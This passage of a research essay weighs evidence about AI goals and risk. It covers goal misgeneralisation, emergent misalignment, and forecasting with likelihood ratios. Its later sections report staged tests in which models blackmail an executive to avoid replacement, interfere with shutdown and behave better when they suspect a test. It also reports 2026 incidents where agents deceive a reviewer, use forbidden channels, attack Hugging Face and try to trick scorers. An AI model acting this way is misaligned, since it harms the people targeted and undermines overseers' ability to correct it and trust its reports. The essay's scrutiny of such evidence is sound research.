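The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the mistake, and higher percentages reduced it further. Davis slightly overstated this result when he cited it against counting arguments. Still, the agents mostly learned to go for the coin, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the mixed levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that an agent that had seen coins only in the rightmost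 fifth of its levels learned to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to seek the coin by practising on levels with moved coins, without any information about rewards in those levels.

Small changes to the training levels don't always work so well. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

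In a different maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, and there is no obvious way to count possible goals that would have predicted the result, which depended on what was easy for this network to learn.

In another game, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key, so keys were useful only as a means of opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, which made collecting every key a good plan. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that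 showed how many it had. The agent seems to have learned a habit of collecting keys that persisted when extra keys stopped being useful. An AI system might likewise pursue resources out of habit, without the reasoning that Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis assumes.

These descriptions of goals are summaries of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues proposed testing them by comparing whether a path looks more like that of an agent heading for a particular place or like the output of an arbitrary set of moves. In a small grid, their method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a path to the place where the goal had been during training came from an agent with a goal. For a memorised route that broke down when the starting point moved, the probability was about 7 per cent. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds and needs a prior probability for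 each possible goal, which is hard to choose.

Even a simple system may not contain a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, used in training, that estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. If the part that chose actions had learned to seek high estimates, the agent would have stayed at the wall when the researchers made it permeable. Instead it kept going right and passed through all 114 times it reached the wall. This fits Belrose and Pope's view that training produces behaviour, which people then summarise as a goal. Much more capable systems may be less fragmented, since planning well may require more consistency than running to the right.

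### Systems that understand their training

Moving the coin in a few levels worked because an agent that has learned to go right then behaves differently from one that has learned to get the coin, and only the second reliably earns the reward. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes pointed out that this might not work on a powerful system that understands it is in training. A schemer would pass every training problem that a helpful system passes, so adding more varied problems of the same kind would not tell them apart. Byrnes was unsure whether this was a good way to think about the best language models of the time, and the CoinRun agents were far from capable of scheming.

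The CoinRun experiments give no direct evidence about how often training produces schemers, because the agents' wrong goals became visible as soon as the coin moved, whereas a schemer would try to hide its goal. Their relevance may depend on when a system's goals settle. If this happens while the system is still too simple to deceive anyone, developers can correct the goals by varying the training, as the researchers did with the coin. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a system's goals if they can still change once it understands what its trainers want. None of these experiments shows whether a large language model's goals settle before it reaches that understanding.

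Most of what researchers know about inductive bias concerns functions and is hard to translate into claims about goals. *qapr 4 inductive biases*, a LessWrong review of research papers, gives an example from the mathematics of very wide networks, which provides a list of functions and how easily a new network could learn each one. These functions are easy to rank by how quickly their outputs change as their inputs change, but much harder to rank by how far learning each one would incline the network "towards liking geese".

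This makes it hard to assess the argument that networks are unlikely to scheme because they tend to learn functions that change gradually. One word in a request can make a language model switch its whole answer from English to French. A sudden change in behaviour can evidently be easy to learn if the network has a clear internal representation of whatever triggers it. Whether "nobody is checking" could become such a trigger depends on the particular network and its training, and can't be determined from the general tendency to learn gradual functions.

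Scherlis and Belrose hope that measurements of volume will eventually help to detect scheming. They also propose measuring the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces the behaviour, which is what counting arguments try to estimate. To apply the method to goals, however, researchers would need test situations in which an honest system and a schemer behave differently. On ordinary questions alone, the two could give the same answers, so the method would not distinguish them.

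## Predictions recorded before the result was known

The most direct way to test an intuition about minds is to treat it as a forecast. Someone who holds the intuition and someone who disagrees each write down how probable they think a particular result is, and then they find out what happens.

Suppose view A gives a result a probability of 0.8 and view B gives it 0.3. If the result occurs, it favours A by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If it doesn't occur, the ratio is 0.2/0.7, which favours B by 3.5 to 1. Ratios from independent tests multiply, so five successes in five such tests favour A by about 135 to 1, while four successes and a failure favour it by only about 14 to 1. Someone who at first thought B ten times as probable as A would, after five successes, think A about 13 times as probable as B.

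The multiplication is correct only if the tests are independent. Five tests on almost identical systems might provide little more evidence than one. The ratio also compares only the views that somebody put forward, and a third view might have predicted all five results with near certainty.

Someone who wants to test an intuition such as "most minds would be indifferent to humans" has to work out how likely it makes a particular experimental result. Two people who share the intuition may arrive at different probabilities. But if they don't write them down before the result is known, they can easily decide afterwards that the intuition implied whatever happened.

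### How well people predict behaviour

People know human minds better than any other kind, but their forecasts of human behaviour can still be very wrong. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other person was acting. Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people in a hundred would continue to the end. Their answers ranged from zero to three and averaged 1.2. In the version he published in 1963, 26 of the 40 volunteers, or 65 per cent, continued to 450 volts.

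Milgram later asked 40 psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would give the highest shock. In the version where volunteers could hear the victim protesting through the wall, 25 out of 40 volunteers gave it. Critics such as Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's archives, have argued that many volunteers suspected a trick. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about obedience than Milgram thought, and some of the forecasters' error came from misjudging what the volunteers would believe.

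People predict some other results much better. For "Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?" (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment. They had paid thousands of people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and had varied the reward or the encouragement between groups. They told the experts how three of the groups had done and asked them to forecast the results of 15 others. The average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Professors were no more accurate than junior researchers, and highly cited researchers were no more accurate than others. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the 15 groups about as well as the experts did.

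Averaging helped because different experts made different mistakes. It couldn't have corrected the forecasts of Milgram's students, because all of them guessed too low, and the highest guess was 3 per cent. DellaVigna and Pope's experts also had three results from the same task to work from, whereas Milgram's forecasters had none from anything similar. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the difference in accuracy, but people who guess what an unfamiliar mind would do usually have no similar results either.

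### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprise of this kind in AI research came from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published a first version of their results in February 2025 and the full account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

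The model also changed in ways unrelated to code. When someone said they were bored, it might suggest taking expired medicine, and it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent before the fine-tuning. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

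Betley and colleagues then changed the training data to find the cause. Secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user asked for it, for example for a class on computer security. Number sequences did have the effect if they were full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to show.

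Before releasing the first version, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the project, reported that people found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in thezvi, *On Emergent Misalignment*). When a reader objected online that the outcome was to be expected, Evans could point to the survey.

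In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans described the survey as "little" and said he knew of no theory that had implied the result. Betley and colleagues also write in their supplementary notes that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues wrote in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that the survey revealed critical gaps in the field's understanding. The survey shows that the researchers who answered would not have predicted the result, but a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so the survey can't provide a likelihood ratio between two theories.

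Yudkowsky was among those who said they were surprised, writing "I wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code makes it bad in general, then its good qualities must be linked, and developers might get more useful work out of AI systems before one turned against them. But he added that this did not change the eventual outcome he expected.

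One popular explanation for GPT-4o's misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code was that the fine-tuning had reversed the rules of good behaviour OpenAI had trained into it. If so, a base model, which has only been through pretraining, should not show the effect, because it has no such rules to reverse. thezvi reported that Claude 3.7 gave an 85 per cent chance that the effect would appear in a base model. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a base model on the insecure code and found a high rate of misaligned answers. If a believer in the reversal theory had put the chance at 20 per cent, the result would count against that theory by more than 4 to 1 (85 to 20). The 20 per cent is invented, since no believer gave a figure. The base model also answered questions only when the researchers placed them inside a piece of code, which makes it harder to tell a misaligned answer from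 bad code.

A commentator who writes as Janus predicted that stronger models would show a stronger effect. This came true for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI hadn't released when Janus made the prediction. Evans suggests that a model has to understand why the hidden flaws are bad before it can generalise from them.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers an explanation that fits the experiments on inductive bias. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Evans similarly observes that human writing contains many characters who are bad in every way, and hardly any who are perfectly ethical except when they write Python. The models' misbehaviour resembled that of a stock villain from human fiction, which counts against the expectation that training would pick an arbitrary goal from a long list.

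Later work complicated this finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. When the lengths were matched, models could be moved repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data that expressed unusual tastes but contained nothing malicious. With data on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) counted as misaligned, and with data on scatological preferences, 4.52 per cent did. An earlier study that used deliberately bad code had found 4.01 per cent. If harmless data can have an effect of that size, an apparent bad intention can't be the whole cause.

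These percentages also depend on how researchers measure them. In both the *Nature* paper and *Position*, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and researchers counted answers below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the rate changes with the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. So a 2024 prediction that "fine-tuning on bad code will make a model misaligned" could have been right or wrong depending on how researchers later chose to measure misalignment.

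### Whether forecasters can improve

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems could predict the effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception. This gave them more than 5,000 forecasting questions of the form "Will training this model on this data make it noticeably more deceptive?" The AI systems answered using the data and a description of the model, without seeing the outcome.

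Leading language models did badly when simply asked to predict whether misbehaviour would increase. One measure was how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the language models scored between 48 and 65. Models asked to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 45.

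Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster in which a language model rated how strongly and broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, combined those ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually was and how the model being trained had behaved beforehand. This forecaster scored 80, although it was tested on stronger models and different datasets from those used to fit the formula.

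They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gets 0.25. Misbehaviour increased in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 per cent would get about 0.17. The new forecaster got 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same information without the fitted formula, ranked the cases almost as well but got 0.206, which is worse than always forecasting 22 per cent.

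Fitting the forecasts to past results improved them, which agrees with Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled judgement needs feedback. But the contest covered only short fine-tuning runs on about a thousand examples each, and choosing a bad option in a quiz isn't the same as behaving badly.

### Intelligence and coherence

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) collected opinions bearing on the intuition that smarter minds are more coherent before anyone had measured this in large models. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that smarter agents tend to behave less coherently. He asked some people to rank animals, well-known humans, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The entities judged smarter were also judged less coherent.

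The survey was small and informal, and it recorded people's opinions of animals and companies. Sohl-Dickstein sent it to his friends, according to Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Jakub thinks it would be more useful to ask how much influence a system has over its surroundings, since a powerful system could do great harm without being perfectly consistent.

The word "coherent" was also ambiguous. A reader of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that the survey's questions mix at least two ideas: whether a single fixed goal explains everything an entity does, and whether the entity acts against its own goals. A bacterium may score well on the first simply because it does so little. A person with a job and a family has several goals but may rarely act against any of them.

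In *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same problem many times and split its errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. They found that this share rises as tasks get harder and as models reason for longer. The effect of model size varied between experiments, though in several of them larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

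The survey and the measurements both indicate that greater ability doesn't reliably bring greater coherence. Their results have little else in common, because the survey compared very different entities, while most of the measured effect came from task difficulty and reasoning length. The paper is also a weaker test of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 prediction than it could have been, because he helped choose the measure after making the prediction.

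By that measure, one model can be more accurate and more consistent than another and still count as far less coherent. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model's answers average 110 with a variance of 25, so its squared bias is 100, its total error is 125, and its incoherence is 20 per cent. A better model's answers average 101 with a variance of 9, so its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 90 per cent. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes a similar criticism and adds that a rock would count as highly coherent.

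Scatter could make up a rising share of a model's error and still be shrinking as models improve, because the total error is falling. This matters to someone who fears a superintelligence with a steady, harmful goal. Still, the paper is evidence against the simple view that a capable model's mistakes all point the same way.

### What language models' grasp of values refuted

In some disputes the two sides disagree about what one of them predicted. Matthew Barnett's "Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument", published on LessWrong in 2023, argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues had once seen specifying human values accurately enough for a machine to use as a major difficulty. By then anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement of whether it was good or bad. Barnett thought this was close to what they had said would be hard to get, and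 that they should become more hopeful.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted that a capable AI would understand human values. He said the hard part was getting those values into the AI's preferences so that it acted on them, which was different from a model being able to predict what people would approve of. His colleague Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" is evidence for Yudkowsky's account.

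Barnett had anticipated the reply. His claim was about whether people would have a usable judge of good and bad outcomes before AI became dangerous. If they did, they could try to train other systems to satisfy it. He wasn't accusing the people he was criticizing of predicting that a superintelligence would be ignorant of human values.

Using likelihood ratios here requires knowing how probable each side would have considered the result beforehand. If both sides would have given a 95 per cent chance that a very capable AI would understand human values, then GPT-4's understanding favours neither side. Someone who thought a usable judge would be very hard to build might have given only a 10 per cent chance of having one by 2023, and GPT-4 would count heavily against that view. But neither Yudkowsky nor his colleagues gave a date or a probability for when a usable judge would be built, so anyone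 who wants to score them has to guess the figure from talks and essays written for other purposes.

Yudkowsky's distinction has held up well. The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned evidently knew what people consider wicked, since they behaved wickedly in many different ways. Barnett's narrower point also seems right insofar as putting human values into a form a machine can use has turned out easier than the older writing suggested, at least for everyday cases.

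### Ngo's request for advance predictions

In written dialogues published in 2021 with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that any system able to accomplish very difficult things must work by searching for actions that lead to a chosen outcome, and that this has dangerous consequences whatever the system is made of. He considered this a deep regularity, comparable to a law of physics. Ngo replied that people came to trust the deep theories of physics because those theories made surprising predictions that turned out to be true, and he asked which advance predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made.

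Yudkowsky answered, in outline, that people overlook many of the theory's successes because they seem obvious, and that this type of theory is better at ruling out possibilities than at predicting what will happen next. For example, a physicist can know that a supposed perpetual motion machine won't work without studying every gear.

This fairly describes how some good theories work, but it doesn't fully answer Ngo. Thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines, which inventors have tried to build for centuries without success. To get similar credit, Yudkowsky would have to name something that his theory rules out and that people could try to build. One candidate is an AI system that completes long, difficult projects but lets people switch it off, even though it wasn't specially trained to allow this. If he replied that today's systems aren't capable enough to count, he would need to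 say in advance how capable a system must be.

The same series of dialogues did produce one disagreement with numerical forecasts. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave 8 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. The outcome favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, but it concerns how fast AI would improve and has very little bearing on what an AI would want.

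### Whether the pessimistic view is untestable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, made Ngo's complaint much more strongly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on parables and makes no testable claims about AI systems that exist before a superintelligence does. Whatever current models do, they argued, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that their theory allowed for it.

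The book's online appendix lists evidence including models that blackmailed people in tests, a model that often cheated at coding, and the chatbot Grok's outburst of antisemitism. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their theory of alien drives predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of it is typical human misbehaviour and fits a theory of human drives better.

Neither side had written down beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour would count as alien. Blackmail is a very human crime, but it would also be useful to an agent that wanted something no human wants. A model's use of blackmail is therefore only weak evidence for one theory over the other, although it is evidence against the view that models would never do such things.

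There is also a tension in the essay. Barnett and colleagues write that the pessimistic theory would most naturally lead us to expect to catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. If the theory does predict such plots, it is testable and doing badly, but otherwise their absence is not evidence against it. A commenter on the essay argued that the theory doesn't predict them yet, because there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from much more capable systems.

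The essay makes a stronger argument about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. They say a model's friendliness is poor evidence about its motives because developers trained it to be friendly. This is reasonable if friendliness is almost certain under both their theory and its rival. But they also count bad incidents in favour of their theory, so a lack of incidents would have to count against it. Suppose their theory gives a 90 per cent chance of at least one serious incident by some date and the rival theory gives 60 per cent. An incident by then would favour their theory by 1.5 to 1, while the absence of one would favour the rival theory by 4 to 1.

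Barnett and colleagues compare distrusting a friendly model to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. That suspicion is absurd because people have eaten many cookies and know how colleagues usually behave. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than people, so the comparison assumes much of what is in dispute.

The book's central claim is about a system that no longer needs human approval, and a direct test of it might come too late to be useful. That doesn't make the claim meaningless or false, but confidence in it has to come from arguments or from its less dramatic implications, which can be tested. For example, the claim that there is no simple, predictable relation between what developers train for and what they get applies to models that exist now.

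The essay's own optimistic claims need the same scrutiny. Barnett and colleagues write that "you do get what you train for", and argue that gradient descent produces a close and predictable relation between training data and behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and the resulting model recommended hiring a hitman. This result, known as emergent misalignment, counts against the claim, and the researchers who answered the survey didn't expect it. An optimist could say that the data portrayed a malicious assistant and the model became one, so training did deliver what was in the data. But a claim that can be made to fit such a result afterwards has the same fault that the essay finds in the book.

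In the forecasting contest, the effects of training were partly predictable, but mainly to a forecaster fitted to past results. This does not fit the strongest wording of either the book or the essay.

Barnett and colleagues also write that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. They could easily have turned this into a forecast, for example by giving a probability that the worst AI accident of the next three years will be of a kind already on a published list, but they did not. They expect AI to pass gradually through many intermediate levels of power, leaving time to correct mistakes, but they do not make this testable by stating how large a jump in ability, over how short a time, would prove them wrong.

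### What a fair test needs

Nobody can sample all possible minds, so both sides first have to name a population that somebody can examine. They might choose the most capable language model that each of five named companies releases in 2028, after its usual training. If they make predictions about "AI" in general, whoever turns out to be wrong can say that the test should have used different systems.

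The two sides also need to agree on the measure before they see any results. Suppose each of the five models runs the same 1,000 long tasks, in which switching off a monitoring program would save time but the instructions forbid it. A log file can record whether the program was switched off, which avoids the arguments about judges and thresholds that surround emergent misalignment. The two sides would agree to count the result as positive if any model switches the program off in more than 1 per cent of its runs, and to check on 31 December 2028.

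Then each side gives its probability of a positive result. If the pessimist says 70 per cent and the optimist says 20, a positive result favours the pessimist by 3.5 to 1 and a negative one favours the optimist by about 2.7 to 1. If the optimist says 65 per cent instead, perhaps because models already cut corners like this, a positive result favours the pessimist by less than 1.1 to 1. They would then learn almost nothing from the experiment about which of them was right, and would do better to look for a result that one of them thinks is unlikely.

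## What current AI systems do, and how far it generalises

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the first artificial minds that people can put into the same open-ended situation hundreds of times to see what they do. Nobody had such evidence when Yudkowsky and Bostrom first wrote about minds in general. Its value depends on how often a disposition appears, in how many attempts, and on what caused it. Developers work hard to shape how their systems behave, so most observations don't show a default disposition, and behaviour that nobody trained for is better evidence of one.

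### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic described an experiment with Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, the report that accompanied its release in May 2025. It connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or stretches of silence. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation.

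The result depended partly on the set-up. When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before anything spiritual happened. But in safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions.

Anthropic called the drift unexpected and said it had not intentionally trained for it. People outside the company had already posted similar conversations between earlier Claude models, though this doesn't show that anyone had predicted the behaviour. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish describe their reactions. Fish had assumed that the posted conversations needed a lot of steering. He wasn't surprised that two copies pushed each other to some extreme, only that it was nearly always this one: "I would not have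 guessed that." Bowman had tried to reproduce the strange prophecies that some outsiders had obtained from Claude, but got almost none.

The writer Scott Alexander explained the drift as a feedback loop. If a model leans slightly towards warmth and curiosity, two copies talking to each other will amplify that lean until it dominates the conversation. Bowman thinks this is about right. Fish points out that simple extrapolation would still have failed, because the conversations pass through distinct phases, from philosophy to manic joy to near silence. The explanation also came after the result, and to predict the result from it, someone would have needed to know which of the model's many slight leanings would dominate.

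The drift also stopped being typical of Claude models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations for each of seven models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 per cent), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 per cent), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (also about 50 per cent). A companion page, *Section 7*, reports that 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, without the earlier bliss.

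The figure of 35 per cent for Opus 4 is lower than the earlier 90 to 100 per cent, seemingly because the later count classified each conversation by its main topic, whereas the earlier one included any conversation that turned to consciousness. Even so, the change between models is large. A generalisation made in 2025 that AI systems turn to mysticism when left alone would have been wrong about the same company's models within a year.

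### Staged tests of survival and power

Researchers who want to know whether a model would protect itself usually have to stage a situation in which it could. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models the job of handling email at an invented company. The model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. The researchers had deliberately left the models hardly any other way to prevent the replacement. The rates show that models from several companies often used blackmail under those conditions, but not how often a model would look for the opportunity.

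Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran a simpler test in the same year. A model worked through maths problems and was warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When also instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, suspected the model was trying to obey an instruction to finish the problems. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped.

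Their result is evidence against the model wanting to survive for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on such a wish. A model that disables a switch so that it can finish its maths problems fits Bostrom's description quite well. But if one clear sentence stops it, the tendency was weak, at least in that model and setting.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, objected to the whole method. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They thought both fields relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, often lacked proper control conditions and attributed humanlike intentions too readily.

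A related problem, according to Bowman, is that some scenarios are so cartoonish that models seem to play along. In one test, every message in an inbox spelled out a terrible crime and the company's reasons for ignoring it. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to an obviously made-up address for an investigative reporter. Bowman says models know this wouldn't work, and he thinks such tests predict real conduct less well than people might suppose.

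Models can also behave better when they suspect a test. In one version of the blackmail test, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Simply lowering or raising the measured rates therefore can't correct for artificial scenarios.

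Good behaviour in a staged conversation may become weaker evidence of how models behave elsewhere as they improve, because more capable models may be better at spotting the staging. According to *Section 7*, Anthropic had models write imitation user messages and then try to tell conversations containing them from real ones. Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above chance, and Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above.

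### The incidents of July 2026

In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents under test acted against real organisations, which let researchers observe something closer to natural behaviour. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

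The overall rate was about 8 per cent, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. The 10 runs that included these actions were not independent of one another. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

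According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the exercise. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had what they needed. AISI hadn't told them not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. No agent tried to break out of the isolated computer it was running on or to attack AISI's own systems. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

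In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a fitting name for an agent that fulfils a request in a way nobody wanted. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers the main sequence of events its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

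In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview, an earlier model, as its best-aligned release by a significant margin. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's belief that the model had no "significant coherent misaligned goals". Mythos 5 could also lack such goals, because an agent can deceive someone for the sake of a task without having a hidden goal. But a model's character in ordinary conversation, which Anthropic also praised, may predict little about its conduct during a long and difficult job.

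The other incident began when OpenAI tested agents on a set of hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to exchange messages and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

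OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700, less than 4 per cent of all the agents, joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined. Neither percentage is a general rate of misconduct, because the lower one includes agents that never found the board and the higher one includes only agents that were already using a forbidden channel.

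To learn the agents' motives, METR had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour and tag every motive that appeared. Of these, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work; 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts; 66 were interested in shared computing resources or passwords; and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR had no time to check the tags carefully. Many agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

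Instrumental convergence predicts some of this well. The agents sought passwords and computing power because these might help with their tasks, though nobody had told them to. It is less accurate about survival. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own attempt, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Several needed persuading, and many already thought their chances were spoiled, so the sacrifice was often small. Still, METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on the group's work, although an agent that cared only about its own score would have had good reason to.

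The agents were therefore considerate towards one another but careless about everyone else. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task and sometimes had ethical doubts, but the doubts very rarely stopped them. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, and a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, asked for its name so that people could honour it.

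In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators later called the incident "absolutely wild". A commenter on that post thought the system was simply trying very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer can help with that.

### How many minds this adds to the sample

As evidence about what most minds do, the attack is closer to one observation than to 700, because most of the 700 agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model and they were reading one another's messages. Running a model many times gives a precise estimate of what that model does in that situation, but very little information about other models.

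Different models aren't independent either, because their developers use similar methods and train them on much of the same public text. The formula by which a hundred related species count as about two independent ones also applies here. If the correlation between any two models were 0.5, the seven models that AISI tested would provide less information than two independent ones.

Models also influence their successors, because the public text that developers collect now includes much writing by earlier assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that if developers left a model's emotional language alone, the model would largely imitate the emotions in its training text, especially those expressed by previous assistants. A trait that appears in one company's model and later in another's may therefore have been copied.

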